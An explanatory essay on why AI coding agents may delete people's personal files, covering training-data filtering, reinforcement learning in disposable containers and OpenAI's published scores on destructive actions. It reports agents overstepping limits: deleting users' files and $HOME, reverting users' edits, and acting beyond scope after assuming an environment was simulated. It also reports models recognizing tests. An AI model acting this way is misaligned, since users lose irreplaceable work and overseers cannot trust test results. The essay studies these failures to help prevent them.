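Volunteers should supply the folders, both to avoid the problem with simulated files and because models can often recognize tests. Anthropic reports that when external testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to distinguish real sessions from reproductions in a test setting, the model was right 78% of the time. An agent that suspects a test may take more care than usual with every file, which could hide a real difference.

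After each run, a program would record whether the agent deleted, moved, kept or asked about the test file. The program should compare contents as well as names, so that it counts a renamed file as moved and an overwritten one as deleted. A question to the user would end the run. Asking needs its own category because an agent that asks more often about unusual files has recognized that it cannot judge them, and counting those runs as "kept" would hide this.

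The log should also show whether the agent opened the file. The agent decides which files to open, so the runs in which it opened the file may differ in other ways, and comparing deletion rates only among those runs could mislead. It is cleaner to repeat the experiment with the text of every file included in the request. If the difference in deletion rates disappears, the agent had probably been relying on its prior instead of reading the files. If the difference remains, the agent is misjudging files that it has read.

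Overeagerness and wrong-target commands should affect both versions about equally, so they would blur a real difference without creating a false one.

People who don't know the owners could provide a baseline. They would receive the same folders and request as the agents, with the same ability to open files, and the owners would say afterwards which files they needed. If these people also delete `CHOIR invoyces!!.txt` twice as often as the same file with a tidier name, the behaviour is not peculiar to language models, although the owner would still lose the invoices. If the difference between the two deletion rates is larger for agents than for people, that would suggest that the cause lies in how the models were trained or set up.

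### How many runs it would take

Suppose that agents delete the conventional version 5% of the time and the unusual version 10% of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs needed with each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size (80% power). With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per version.

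The answer depends strongly on how often agents delete the file at all.

| Deletion rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.3% and 0.6% | About 7,800 |

If deletions were as rare as destructive acts in Anthropic's simulated production test, detecting even a doubling would take many runs. A small pilot should therefore come first, to find folders in which the test file is a plausible candidate for deletion. If the signs of use were too strong, the agent would keep both versions every time, and the experiment would find no difference even if the bias exists.

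One experiment can test all four features by combining them in all 16 possible ways, with 54 runs of each combination. Of the 864 runs, each feature has its conventional version in 432 and its unusual version in the other 432. (The 1997 files need a current format that already existed then, such as PDF.) This works if the features have roughly independent effects. Making four comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold would bring the total to about 1,230 runs. Anthropic's behavioural audit had 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a*, so a developer could easily run an experiment of this size.

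The test should spread its runs over dozens of folders, each with both versions of the file, because running the agent 864 times on one person's folder would give a very precise result about that folder only. Comparing the agents' difference between versions with the strangers' would take roughly twice as many trials per version, because both estimates are uncertain, but each volunteer could judge many folders.

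A negative result would also limit how large the bias could be. If agents deleted both versions 5% of the time over 430 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points. A doubling from 5% to 10% would then be very unlikely for those agents and folders, but a smaller bias would still be possible.

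## How software repositories differ from people's own folders

An experiment with matched files could show that agents are biased against unusual files, but not where the bias came from. One possible source is the training data, which includes a lot of public code from repositories, the project folders that programmers keep under version control.

Outsiders can't check this directly, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the training sets of their current models. The nearest substitute is an open dataset whose makers explained how they built it. Frontier companies may filter their code differently, so this dataset is only one example of how code is filtered.

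### How a public code dataset is built

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset The Stack v2 and the StarCoder2 models trained on it. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) calls the dataset the largest open code dataset suitable for training, with about 67.5 TB of data and 900 billion tokens.

BigCode, an open collaboration led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, took its data from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. It used all the GitHub repositories in the archive but kept only the latest committed version of each one's main branch, the official line of development. It left out files above 10 MB when compressed, code under commercial or copyleft licences, and the work of developers who had opted out. Fifteen volunteers then reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130 for low quality.

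Automatic filters also remove files that make poor training material for a code model. Many personal files would fail the same rules, as the invented examples on the right show.

| Target | Rule for removal | A personal file that would also fail |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized files | More than 100,000 lines, or more than 512 for plain text | Three years of notes in one text file |
| Generated files | A phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines | A pension statement with that phrase at the top |
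| Files with few letters | Less than 25% alphabetic characters | Household accounts in columns of figures |
| Encoded data | Long runs of characters that stand for something else, such as an image | A saved email with a photograph attached |
| Miscellaneous text files | Any name except "readme", "notes", "todo" and a few others | `letter to Margaret.txt` |
| Near-duplicates | At least about 70% overlap in short word sequences with another file | The earlier of two drafts of a will |

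When several files were near-duplicates, BigCode kept the one from the repository with the most stars and forks, which are signs of popularity on GitHub, and broke ties by choosing the latest commit. This is sensible for code, but in a family's papers the older and less popular version may be the one that matters.

For 32 popular programming languages, the filters cut the deduplicated dataset from 784 million files to 528 million in the version that BigCode used to train its largest model. The volume fell by 70%, from about 6.5 TB to 1.9 TB. Photographs, songs and other binary files (files that hold something other than text) have no obvious place in such a dataset, because BigCode sorted its files by programming language.

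None of these rules measures whether anybody needs a file. The filters leave fewer household accounts in a model's training data, but the model can't learn from this that such accounts are worthless, because the removed files aren't in the data.

The Stack v2 contains little about which files programmers choose to delete. BigCode took only the latest commit of each project, which leaves out everything the project discarded earlier. The dataset does include pull requests (proposed changes and the discussion of them), but BigCode removed from these the files that a change added or deleted outright. A model would have to learn about deletion from other parts of the data, such as commands in scripts and programmers' lists of files to leave out.

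### What projects choose not to record

Those lists are `.gitignore` files. GitHub publishes templates for common languages and tools, and offers them to users who create a repository. GitHub's *A collection of .gitignore templates* says the templates help people avoid committing "unimportant files".

An older copy of the templates, in Gitea's *Synced gitignores with github repo*, gives a good idea of what programmers count as unimportant. The patterns cover the usual build folders, temporary files and logs (`build/`, `tmp/`, `*.tmp` and `*.log`), but also `Mkfile.old`, `Backup*/`, `screenshot*.png` and, for Java projects, every `*.zip` and `*.rar`. One comment marks a group of compiled files as "safe to delete".

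Individual projects add their own patterns. The ignore file for Moby, the software behind Docker, covers all files ending in `.bak` or `.orig`, according to a copy hosted by Fuchsia, an operating-system project at Google. Perl's source code includes a similar skip list for one module, with patterns for `.old`, `.bak` and any path that starts with "backup".

A comment in one template gives the reasoning: "Backup files are not needed, because we have git". The same line appears in the ignore file of a project in Debian's source archive. In a project, Git keeps the earlier versions, and a compiler can rebuild `build/` from the source code. A home folder usually has neither safeguard, and a letter from 1997 cannot be regenerated.

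GitHub's *KiCad*, a change to the template for a circuit-design program, quotes a note that many users saw the program's old backup files as "annoying clutter". These were copies the program made at every save, not files the users had made themselves. An agent that has learned only to associate "backup" with "clutter" would miss that difference.

Even in software, some ignored files can't be rebuilt. Gitea's ignore templates cover `secring.*`, where the encryption program GPG has traditionally kept a user's secret keys. Projects ignore this file because it would be dangerous to publish, and an owner who loses the only copy may never read their encrypted files again. Ignore lists mix worthless files with secret ones, so an agent shouldn't use them as lists of what to delete.

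Models can learn about deletion more directly from scripts. The training data for the largest StarCoder2 model includes about 10 million shell scripts and 2.8 million Makefiles, which contain instructions for building programs. By convention, a Makefile has a command called `clean` that deletes whatever the build produced. So to a programmer, "clean" often means deleting things that the computer can make again. A model might apply that meaning to the request "clean up this folder", though this is a guess. Researchers could test it by changing the request to "tidy this folder" and comparing the number of deletions.

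### What people keep on their computers

Dinneen and Julien (2019), in *What's in People's Digital File Collections?*, examined 348 collections with about 50 million files. Between 2016 and 2018, volunteers downloaded a program, pointed it to the places where they managed files and sent back the results. The program recorded file extensions and other properties but not names, though it noted when a name occurred more than once. It skipped hidden files, and it skipped known system folders unless the volunteer said they managed files there.

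Only 39 of the volunteers used their computer for personal matters alone. Their collections typically had 45,000 to 85,000 files. Images made up 22–29% and text documents just 3–5%, which still comes to roughly 2,000 documents. Audio files varied from 1% to 20%. Backup files were very rare, with a dozen or so in a typical collection. (These are ranges because the collections differed enormously from one another.)

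The whole sample contained 85,000 file extensions. Categorizing the 453 most common ones was enough to identify the type of more than three quarters of the files, so most of the other extensions are very rare. An agent that works on many people's computers will regularly come across extensions it has hardly ever seen, and files with such extensions are a normal part of what people keep.

The personal collections partly resembled repositories, because development files, such as source code and web scripts, made up 4–35% of them. Dinneen and Julien could not explain why there were so many. IT workers' collections, with up to 49% development files and fewer images, were closer to the code data used to train models. Early users of agents were mostly programmers, so their folders probably suited the models better than most people's do.

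Agents can also mistake different files for duplicates. In personal collections, 20–26% of files shared a name with another file, but Dinneen and Julien warn that files with the same name can have different contents. Cameras reuse numbers, so a collection may well contain two different pictures called `IMG_0412.JPG`, and an agent that removed duplicates by name would delete one of them. BigCode avoided this problem by comparing the files' contents.

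The number of files matters too. *The Scale and Structure of Personal File Collections* (Dinneen, Frissen and Julien, 2019) studied the same 348 collections and found that a typical one held 30,000 to 190,000 files, in folder trees about twice as tall as earlier research had suggested. An agent that opened one file per turn for 300 turns would see 1% of a collection of 30,000. It can read files faster with a script, but then the model sees only what the script prints. For most of the collection, it has to rely on file names, locations and its prior expectations.

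File size explains little of the difference between software repositories and personal folders. *How Big Are Peoples' Computer Files?* (Dinneen and Nguyen, 2021) found that half of the files in personal collections were smaller than about 5 KB and most were under 8 MB. Nearly all of them would have been within BigCode's 10 MB limit.

The sample was limited to volunteers, who were 30 years old on average and 63% male. The data are at least eight years old, and people may since have moved many of their photographs to online storage. The studies also counted people's files without measuring whether they needed them, so a large share of the 50 million files could be junk that people never deleted.

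### The example folder by both standards

The seven items from the invented home folder look quite different depending on which kind of folder an agent expects.

| Item | By the habits of a software project | In this home folder |
|---|---|---|
| `node_modules` | Ignored, because one command rebuilds it | The same |
| `notes.bak` | Ignored, because the original is next to it | No original exists |
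| `letters97` | Hardly ever present | Ordinary documents in an old format |
| `100CANON` | Hardly ever present, since images in projects are mostly icons and screenshots | Images, one of the most common types |
| `taxes_old_FINAL2.xlsx` | A bad habit, because Git stores old versions under a single name | The name is the only record of which version this is |
| `untitled folder` | Invisible, because Git does not record empty folders | Empty here too |
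| `jan.sh` | A familiar type, with a mention somewhere else in the project if it is in use | The only mention is in the computer's scheduler |

The two standards give the same result for `node_modules` and the empty folder, and conflict most directly over `notes.bak`. Programmers have marked files like this as unimportant in a great many ignore files.

The spreadsheet and the script would mislead an agent less directly. In a project with version control, "old" in a file name suggests that somebody forgot to delete a stale copy. An agent that searched the folder for mentions of `jan.sh` would find none, which in a repository would be decent evidence that the script is no longer used.

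Code data contains no standard for judging the letters and the photographs. Ignore lists don't cover Ami Pro documents or camera folders, and hardly any project contains them. A model trained only on code would have no particular reason to treat such files as worthless.

BigCode's rule for text files would also remove both files in one pair from the proposed experiment, `choir-invoices.txt` and `CHOIR invoyces!!.txt`, because neither name is on its short list, which includes "readme" and "notes". If agents delete the untidily named file more often, the contents of this dataset would not explain it. The cause would more likely be a general preference for tidy names, which a model could learn from style guides or from the names of source files.

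### From training data to deletions

A scarcity of personal files in the training data does not necessarily mean that a model will treat them as worthless. Unfamiliarity could just as well make an agent careful. The argument from training data is strongest where the data contain an explicit lesson that such files are disposable, as they do for `.bak`, `.old` and `tmp/`, and much weaker for family photographs.

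Any explicit lesson an agent learns from repositories could do real damage in home folders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of `.bak` files in repositories are redundant but only 70% of those in home folders are. An agent that assumes the repository rate and deletes a dozen `.bak` files from a home folder will expect to lose something of value about once in eight clean-ups, but it will actually lose between three and four valuable files per clean-up on average.

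Models are also trained on much more than code. Even the training mix for StarCoder2, a specialist coding model, includes English Wikipedia, about 11 million questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and more than 3,500 free programming books. General-purpose models are trained on far more ordinary prose, which presumably includes advice on backups, archivists' guidance and stories by people who lost every picture of their children. If someone asks a current model what to rescue from a failing laptop, its answer will probably start with the photographs.

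If so, the model has the knowledge but may not use it during a clean-up. A language model's output depends heavily on the text in its context. A session full of shell commands and file paths resembles text in which programmers treat `.bak` files as junk more than it resembles an article about family archives. The model might therefore act on the programmers' assumption even though it would reject it in conversation. Later training on scored tasks may strengthen this habit, whatever the original data contained.

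For frontier models, this explanation seems more plausible than ignorance, at least in the case of photographs and letters. But none of the evaluations described so far tests it.

### Telling missing knowledge from unused knowledge

The simplest test would give the same model the same folder in two separate sessions. In the first, the model would have no tools, and researchers would show it the file listing and some file contents, then ask which items the owner could not replace. In the second, it would have tools and a request to clean up the folder. If the model identifies the letters as irreplaceable in the first session but deletes them in the second, it has the knowledge but isn't using it. If it gets the letters wrong both times, it probably lacks the knowledge.

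Asking a model about irreplaceable files cues it to look for some. Researchers could weaken this cue by asking the model to describe each item and say what should happen to it, without mentioning loss.

Researchers could also vary the setting while keeping the folder and the request fixed. Half of the sessions could begin with an unrelated bug fix and the other half with help on a birthday invitation. Neither task indicates whether `notes.bak` has a copy, so a difference in deletions would suggest that the coding setting affects the agent's behaviour. Researchers should avoid cues such as a Git repository in the folder, because a `.bak` file is more likely to be redundant in a repository and the agent would have a good reason to behave differently.

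Researchers could also add one sentence to the request: "Some files on this computer cannot be replaced." The sentence doesn't identify any file, so an agent that then spares the right ones must already have known how to recognize them. The test also has to count junk deletions, because the agent might just delete less of everything. Suppose it normally deletes `node_modules` in 95% of runs and `notes.bak` in 40%. If the extra sentence changes these rates to 93% and 5%, it has led the agent to use what it already knew about which files matter. If the rates change to 50% and 20%, the agent has only become more cautious, roughly halving its deletions of both.

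Open models allow a more direct check on the data. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* used StarCoder2 to study how much training code an attacker can extract, partly because anyone can inspect the model's training data. Researchers could use that data to count how often each file ending appears in an ignore list or a deletion command, then check whether the model's own deletions follow those counts. They could also train one copy of the model further on listings of volunteers' home folders, with the owners' notes about what they needed, and train another copy on the same amount of extra code. If only the first copy improved on new people's folders, and a reminder had not helped before the training, that would be good evidence that the model had lacked knowledge. But StarCoder2 is small and dates from 2024, so the models that people now give access to their home folders may not have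 the same gap.

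## How training on scored tasks can make surrounding files worthless

After a model has learned from text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a training program adjusts it toward behaviour that earns a higher score. For coding agents, the tasks are mostly fixing or adding to software, on a computer that exists only for one attempt. Nobody owns the other files on that computer, and the score rarely depends on them. A model could therefore learn to be careless with files even if it had learned from text that photographs matter.

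### One attempt from start to finish

A typical attempt goes like this:

1. A program starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files.
2. The container holds a repository at a chosen commit, plus the packages the project needs.
3. The model receives a task, such as a bug report.
4. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, perhaps for a hundred turns. Researchers call the whole sequence a rollout.
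5. A grader runs the project's tests and turns the result into a score, often 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.
6. The training program makes the commands in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
7. The container is gone, along with everything in it.

In common training methods, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and every command in an attempt becomes more or less likely depending on whether that attempt scored above or below the average. If a successful attempt happened to begin with `rm -rf tmp build`, training makes that deletion slightly more likely, along with the command that fixed the bug. Over many attempts, these accidental effects mostly cancel out, leaving the habits that correlate with passing tests.

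Frontier companies don't publish their training environments, but academic groups have released some. SWE-Gym has about 2,400 Python tasks from real projects. SWE-smith has about 50,000 tasks, most of them with bugs deliberately added to working code. Both check a fix by running the project's tests. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

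The requirement that old tests still pass penalizes some damage, because an agent that deletes a module the tests import will fail. But an agent can delete a file that no test uses without affecting its score. Graders of this type also commonly take only the agent's changes to the repository, apply them to a clean copy and run the tests there, so they don't detect anything the agent deleted elsewhere on the original machine.

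This could produce the bias that the hypothesis describes. The files that tests need mostly have conventional names and locations, such as a source folder called `src`, and deleting them lowers the score, while deleting a stray `notes.bak` would not. A model might therefore learn to be careful only with files that look like part of a project. It might also learn nothing about stray files, because a container built for one project holds few of them, and so keep whatever prior it had before.

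### A two-point advantage

Let R be the score on the task, D the damage to surrounding files and λ (lambda) the weight that the user gives to damage. Ordinary training and the user then want different things:

Training maximizes: E[R]

The user wants: E[R] − λE[D]

E stands for the average over many attempts. In an invented example, an agent can follow one of two policies, or ways of behaving. The careful policy leaves surrounding files alone and passes 80% of tests. The wipe-first policy deletes everything outside the source code before it starts and passes 82%, because files left over from an earlier build sometimes make good code fail.

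Training selects the wipe-first policy because it scores 0.82 and the careful policy scores 0.80. The user is better off with the careful policy whenever 0.80 > 0.82 − λD, or λD > 0.02. If D is 1 when all the surrounding files are lost, this holds for any user who would give up more than two percentage points of test success to save them. Anyone with family photographs on the computer would give up far more, since an agent can retry a failed coding task.

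Suppose the model currently follows each policy half the time. The average score is then 0.81. Wipe-first attempts average 0.01 more and careful ones 0.01 less, so training shifts the model slightly toward wiping. With all-or-nothing scores, detecting this gap reliably would take about 6,000 attempts of each kind, which is a lot for an experiment but probably not for training a frontier model.

The argument depends on wiping having some advantage. If wiping didn't affect test results, training would neither encourage nor discourage it, and the habit would have to come from somewhere else, such as the shell scripts in the model's training data. A second possible advantage is that not looking saves time, which matters because attempts usually have a limit on turns or text. If inspecting folders before deleting them makes an agent run out of turns in an extra 2% of attempts, the agent loses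 about as much as the careful policy does in the example.

Coding agents are one case of a more general problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls "negative side effects". In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't take the vase into account. One remedy the paper discusses is to penalize the robot's impact on its surroundings, measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. The paper also suggests that a lesson about side effects might carry over between tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

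Penalizing damage is awkward in a disposable container because wiping it does no real harm. To add a penalty, a developer has to plant files that stand in for a person's work and check whether they survive.

The planted work also has to appear often enough. Suppose it appears in one attempt in a hundred, and the model loses a full point for destroying it. The average penalty for wiping is 0.01, less than the 0.02 gained by wiping, so training still favours wiping. The penalty and the gain are equal when planted work appears in one attempt in fifty. Even with a large enough penalty, the model might learn to recognize the attempts with planted work, take care in those and wipe in the rest. Its behaviour on a real computer would then depend on how closely that computer resembled the planted cases.

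### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI has trained its Codex models in roughly this way. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. OpenAI warns that simple-sounding requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve dangerous commands. One of its examples is `git clean -xfd`, which deletes untracked files, including those Git has been told to ignore. In a repository, that command would delete `notes.bak`.

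A plausible reason for the finding is that nobody but the agent changes anything in an ordinary training container. If a file changes halfway through the task and the agent didn't change it, something has apparently gone wrong, and restoring the earlier version is a sensible repair. On a shared computer, somebody else may have made the change, and restoring the earlier version could erase an hour of their work.

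OpenAI responded by adding a "user model", a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarding the agent if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it for the next model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

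In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added results from a harder test, in which agents had to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work in place. The table gives both sets of scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user work when undoing its own | What OpenAI reports about training or prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
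| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | Simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | Simulated user |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | Simulated user, extra instructions |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when run again in July) | 0.57 | Practice at undoing only its own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | Trained to do without extra cautious prompting |

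If the first score is the share of attempts without a destructive action, failures fell from 34% for GPT-5-Codex to 12% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing doesn't fit very well with the simulated user being responsible for all of this improvement. The score rose four points with GPT-5.1-Codex and another five with Codex-Max, but the November card describes the training only for Codex-Max. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and gained one point. The largest gain, twelve points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added the extra instructions.

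OpenAI later explained that it had evaluated earlier models with extra prompting meant to keep them from overwriting users' changes. It hasn't published a comparison of one model trained with and without the simulated user. The training probably helped, since it rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, but how much of the improvement it caused is unknown.

The drop to 0.83 may also reflect a difference in prompting rather than worse training. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without extra instructions to be careful. If GPT-5.5 still had such instructions when OpenAI reran it, Sol was doing a harder version of the test.

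In July OpenAI also reported how often models completed the task correctly without overwriting the user's data. Like Anthropic's production test, this score penalizes doing nothing. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, so Sol failed the task in about half of the attempts where it preserved the user's changes. A combined score like this is also reasonable to train on, because an agent can't make up for destroyed work by passing more tests.

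OpenAI then published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. The Astra card has no section on the overwriting test. It reports a different test, set in simulated workplaces, in which destructive actions fell from 2.9% for Sol to 0.0% for Astra. That is a good result, but it can't be added to the series in the table because the tests differ. OpenAI also notes that its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they arise. In the formula, λ is no longer zero for those actions, but the penalty may not protect a file that the agent deletes during an authorized clean-up.

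### A lesson that did not carry over

GPT-5.3-Codex had learned to leave a user's conflicting edits alone, scoring 0.88. But when it had to clean up after itself, it preserved the user's work at a rate of only 0.08, worse than its predecessor. Its rate of what OpenAI calls "perfect reversion", which presumably means undoing all of its own changes and nothing else, was 0.01.

Both tasks require respect for other people's work, but what the model learned from one apparently didn't help with the other. Amodei and colleagues hoped that robots would learn once and for all not to knock over furniture, which looks optimistic in this case. Perhaps the model had learned only a narrow rule, such as "don't revert an edit that appears while I'm working". It may also have lost track of who had changed what, because the sessions were long and OpenAI chose difficult ones. A single Git command can return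 a whole project to its last commit, and an agent that can't remember its own edits might well use it.

OpenAI responded by training agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for perfect reversion, up from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It scored 0.57 for preserving user work, up from 0.53, so it still failed to preserve that work in more than 40% of these difficult cases.

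This training addresses the mistake behind many of the reported incidents, in which agents mistook the owner's files for their own leftovers. But it came before GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions in July, so it either didn't cover errors like the one with `$HOME` or didn't reliably prevent them.

Disposable containers may help explain that error. A coding container usually keeps the repository outside the home folder, and the home folder holds nothing anyone wants. A model that deleted `$HOME` by mistake during training would often still pass its tests, so training would do little to correct the mistake. OpenAI has not said that this happened.

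### Mistaking a real computer for a disposable one

A model might also be careless because it thinks it is still in training or in a test. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that careless behaviour may come from models "mistakenly believing they are only in a toy environment". The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra, adds in the same card that in earlier security incidents outside tests, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted beyond the scope of their task.

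It is hard to say how much training on scored tasks contributes to lost files. In the real Codex sessions that OpenAI used for its simulations, models showed signs of thinking they were in an evaluation about 0.76% of the time. That is too rare to explain a general habit of deleting without looking, though models may not write down every assumption. A model trained in throwaway containers could treat a computer as disposable without considering whether it is.

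An agent that believes the whole computer is disposable would be as careless with `notes.md` as with `notes.bak`, whereas an agent biased against unusual files would be more careless with `notes.bak`. A folder full of letters and holiday pictures might even make the first agent more careful, because test environments seldom contain them.

### From fresh edits to old letters

OpenAI's finding is the best published evidence that something can be at greater risk because a person put it in a folder where the agent didn't expect it. It also suggests developers can reduce the risk by rewarding agents for leaving unexpected changes alone. Both points concern code that somebody had just edited.

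Letters from 1997 are old, were there before the agent arrived, and aren't in the way of a bug fix, whereas those edits were new, inside the project, and in conflict with what the agent was trying to do in training. If Codex models removed the edits because they were obstacles, we can't infer from this how they would treat the letters, but if they removed the edits because the folder no longer looked as they expected, they might also remove letters in an obsolete format. OpenAI published no rates for its original observation and no comparison with changes from other sources, such as a second program, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

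A developer could separate these explanations by testing the same few paragraphs in three forms: as an edit that conflicts with the task, as an edit to a file the task doesn't touch, and as a file that was there from the beginning. If the model removes only what gets in the way of the task, only the first should be at risk. If it tends to remove unexpected changes, both edits would be at risk. If it also deletes the file that was there from the beginning, and does so more often when the file has an odd name, that would be some evidence for the hypothesis.

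The role of training is easier to test, at least for a company that keeps copies of a model from different stages. It could give each copy the matched folders with `notes.md` or `notes.bak`. If scored tasks make models careless in general, later copies should delete both files more often. If the tests teach models to protect only what looks like part of a project, the gap between the two files should widen in later copies. OpenAI already tracks throughout training how often Astra's reasoning about oversight shapes its behaviour, so tracking deletion rates the same way should be feasible.

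## How models handle unusual text and old code

Developers can't grade a joke or a letter of complaint with automated tests, as they can a bug fix, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train the model toward the ones people prefer. If people prefer conventional text, the model will learn to write it, and might also come to treat unconventional files as inferior. Researchers have measured the first part of that chain fairly well.

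### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias. In slightly simplified notation, they model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here u is the answer's real usefulness, ε is noise, and p(y | x) is the probability that the base model (the model before this tuning) would give that answer. The base model was trained on an enormous amount of text, so its probabilities are a reasonable measure of how typical an answer is. The weight α is the extra credit raters give for typicality alone.

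To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that when an answer goes from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rises by 17 to 19 percentage points.

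Bias may explain only part of this preference. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and if typical answers are often clearer, raters have a good reason to prefer them.

The tuning then amplifies the preference. It maximizes the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best solution is:

p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

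If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative odds. Suppose a base model names a file of meeting notes `notes.md` 80% of the time and `scribbles.md` 20% of the time, and both names are equally good. With an invented γ of 3, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1, and `scribbles.md` appears in only about 1.5% of answers. (The measured values of α don't fit straight into this formula, because they use the average probability per token and not that of the whole answer.)

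Tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can also make output too varied, depending on the model and the data, though it reports that training on preferences tends to reduce variety. Unusual answers also remain available after tuning, and a model that hardly ever writes `scribbles.md` has still learned that people use such names. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

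### Popular libraries

Models show a similar preference in code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that required an external library (a package of ready-made code) but didn't name one. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries in total, compared with 34 in the reference solutions, so the small number seems less surprising than Twist and colleagues consider it.

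The results for programming languages are harder to explain away. The researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a fast trading platform, and asked each model to start writing the code. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. When the researchers asked the models which language would be best for each project, their top recommendation matched the language they used most often in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

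A similar gap between advice and action could put family photographs at risk. But the eight models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and they were starting projects from scratch. Agents seem more restrained in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests and found that only 1.3% added a new library. Those pull requests added 1,119 different libraries, so agents don't always choose the same ones.

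### Old code that models keep using

The libraries the models use most tend to be old. The models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of Twist and colleagues' tasks, and never used Polars, a fast-growing alternative from 2020. For web servers, 88% of answers used Flask (2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018).

Models also reproduce deprecated calls, which a library's makers advise programmers to stop using. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found this problem in every model it tested, and found that the surrounding code influenced how a model completed a call. Models probably reproduce old calls because those calls have had more time to accumulate in the training data. A call that programmers used for ten years will appear far more often than a replacement they have used for one. Current agents can run their code and read the deprecation warnings, so they probably make this mistake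 less often than the models of 2024.

A bias toward typical text therefore often favours old text. It would work against the letters in `letters97` only because Ami Pro files are rare, and would favour something equally old that millions of people still use. If agents do delete old letters more readily than new ones, typicality bias can't explain that by the letters' age alone.

### How an agent decides that code is dead

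Another reason for agents to distrust old code is that some of it is dead. Programmers recognize dead code by several clues, and the choir's January script, `jan.sh`, would look dead by all of them.

| Clue | Why it suggests dead code | Why `jan.sh` has it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No other file mentions it | Something has to call live code | The computer's scheduler calls it from outside the folder |
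| No test covers it | Projects test the code they rely on | Few people write tests for a personal script |
| The last edit was years ago | Programmers keep adapting live code | A script that works needs no edits |
| No recent output | Live code leaves logs or results | It runs once a year |

A lack of recent runs is weak evidence that a script is abandoned if the script might run only rarely. Suppose the agent finds no sign that `jan.sh` ran in the past 90 days. An abandoned script would leave no sign, but a script that runs once a year would also leave none about 75% of the time. An agent that started with even odds between the two should now be only 57% confident that the script is abandoned. If the alternative were a weekly script, finding no runs in 90 days would be nearly conclusive. Listing the scheduled jobs would show whether the script is still scheduled, and on most Macs and Linux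 computers `crontab -l` lists many of them.

References can be misleading inside software projects too. Some programs build a function's name while running, so a text search never finds the call, and the code that uses a published library is in other people's projects. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a specialized detector that scored over 94% on a measure that penalizes both missed dead code and false alarms, well ahead of the general-purpose GPT-4o. Even a perfect detector of this kind would need to look beyond the code to find the choir's scheduler entry.

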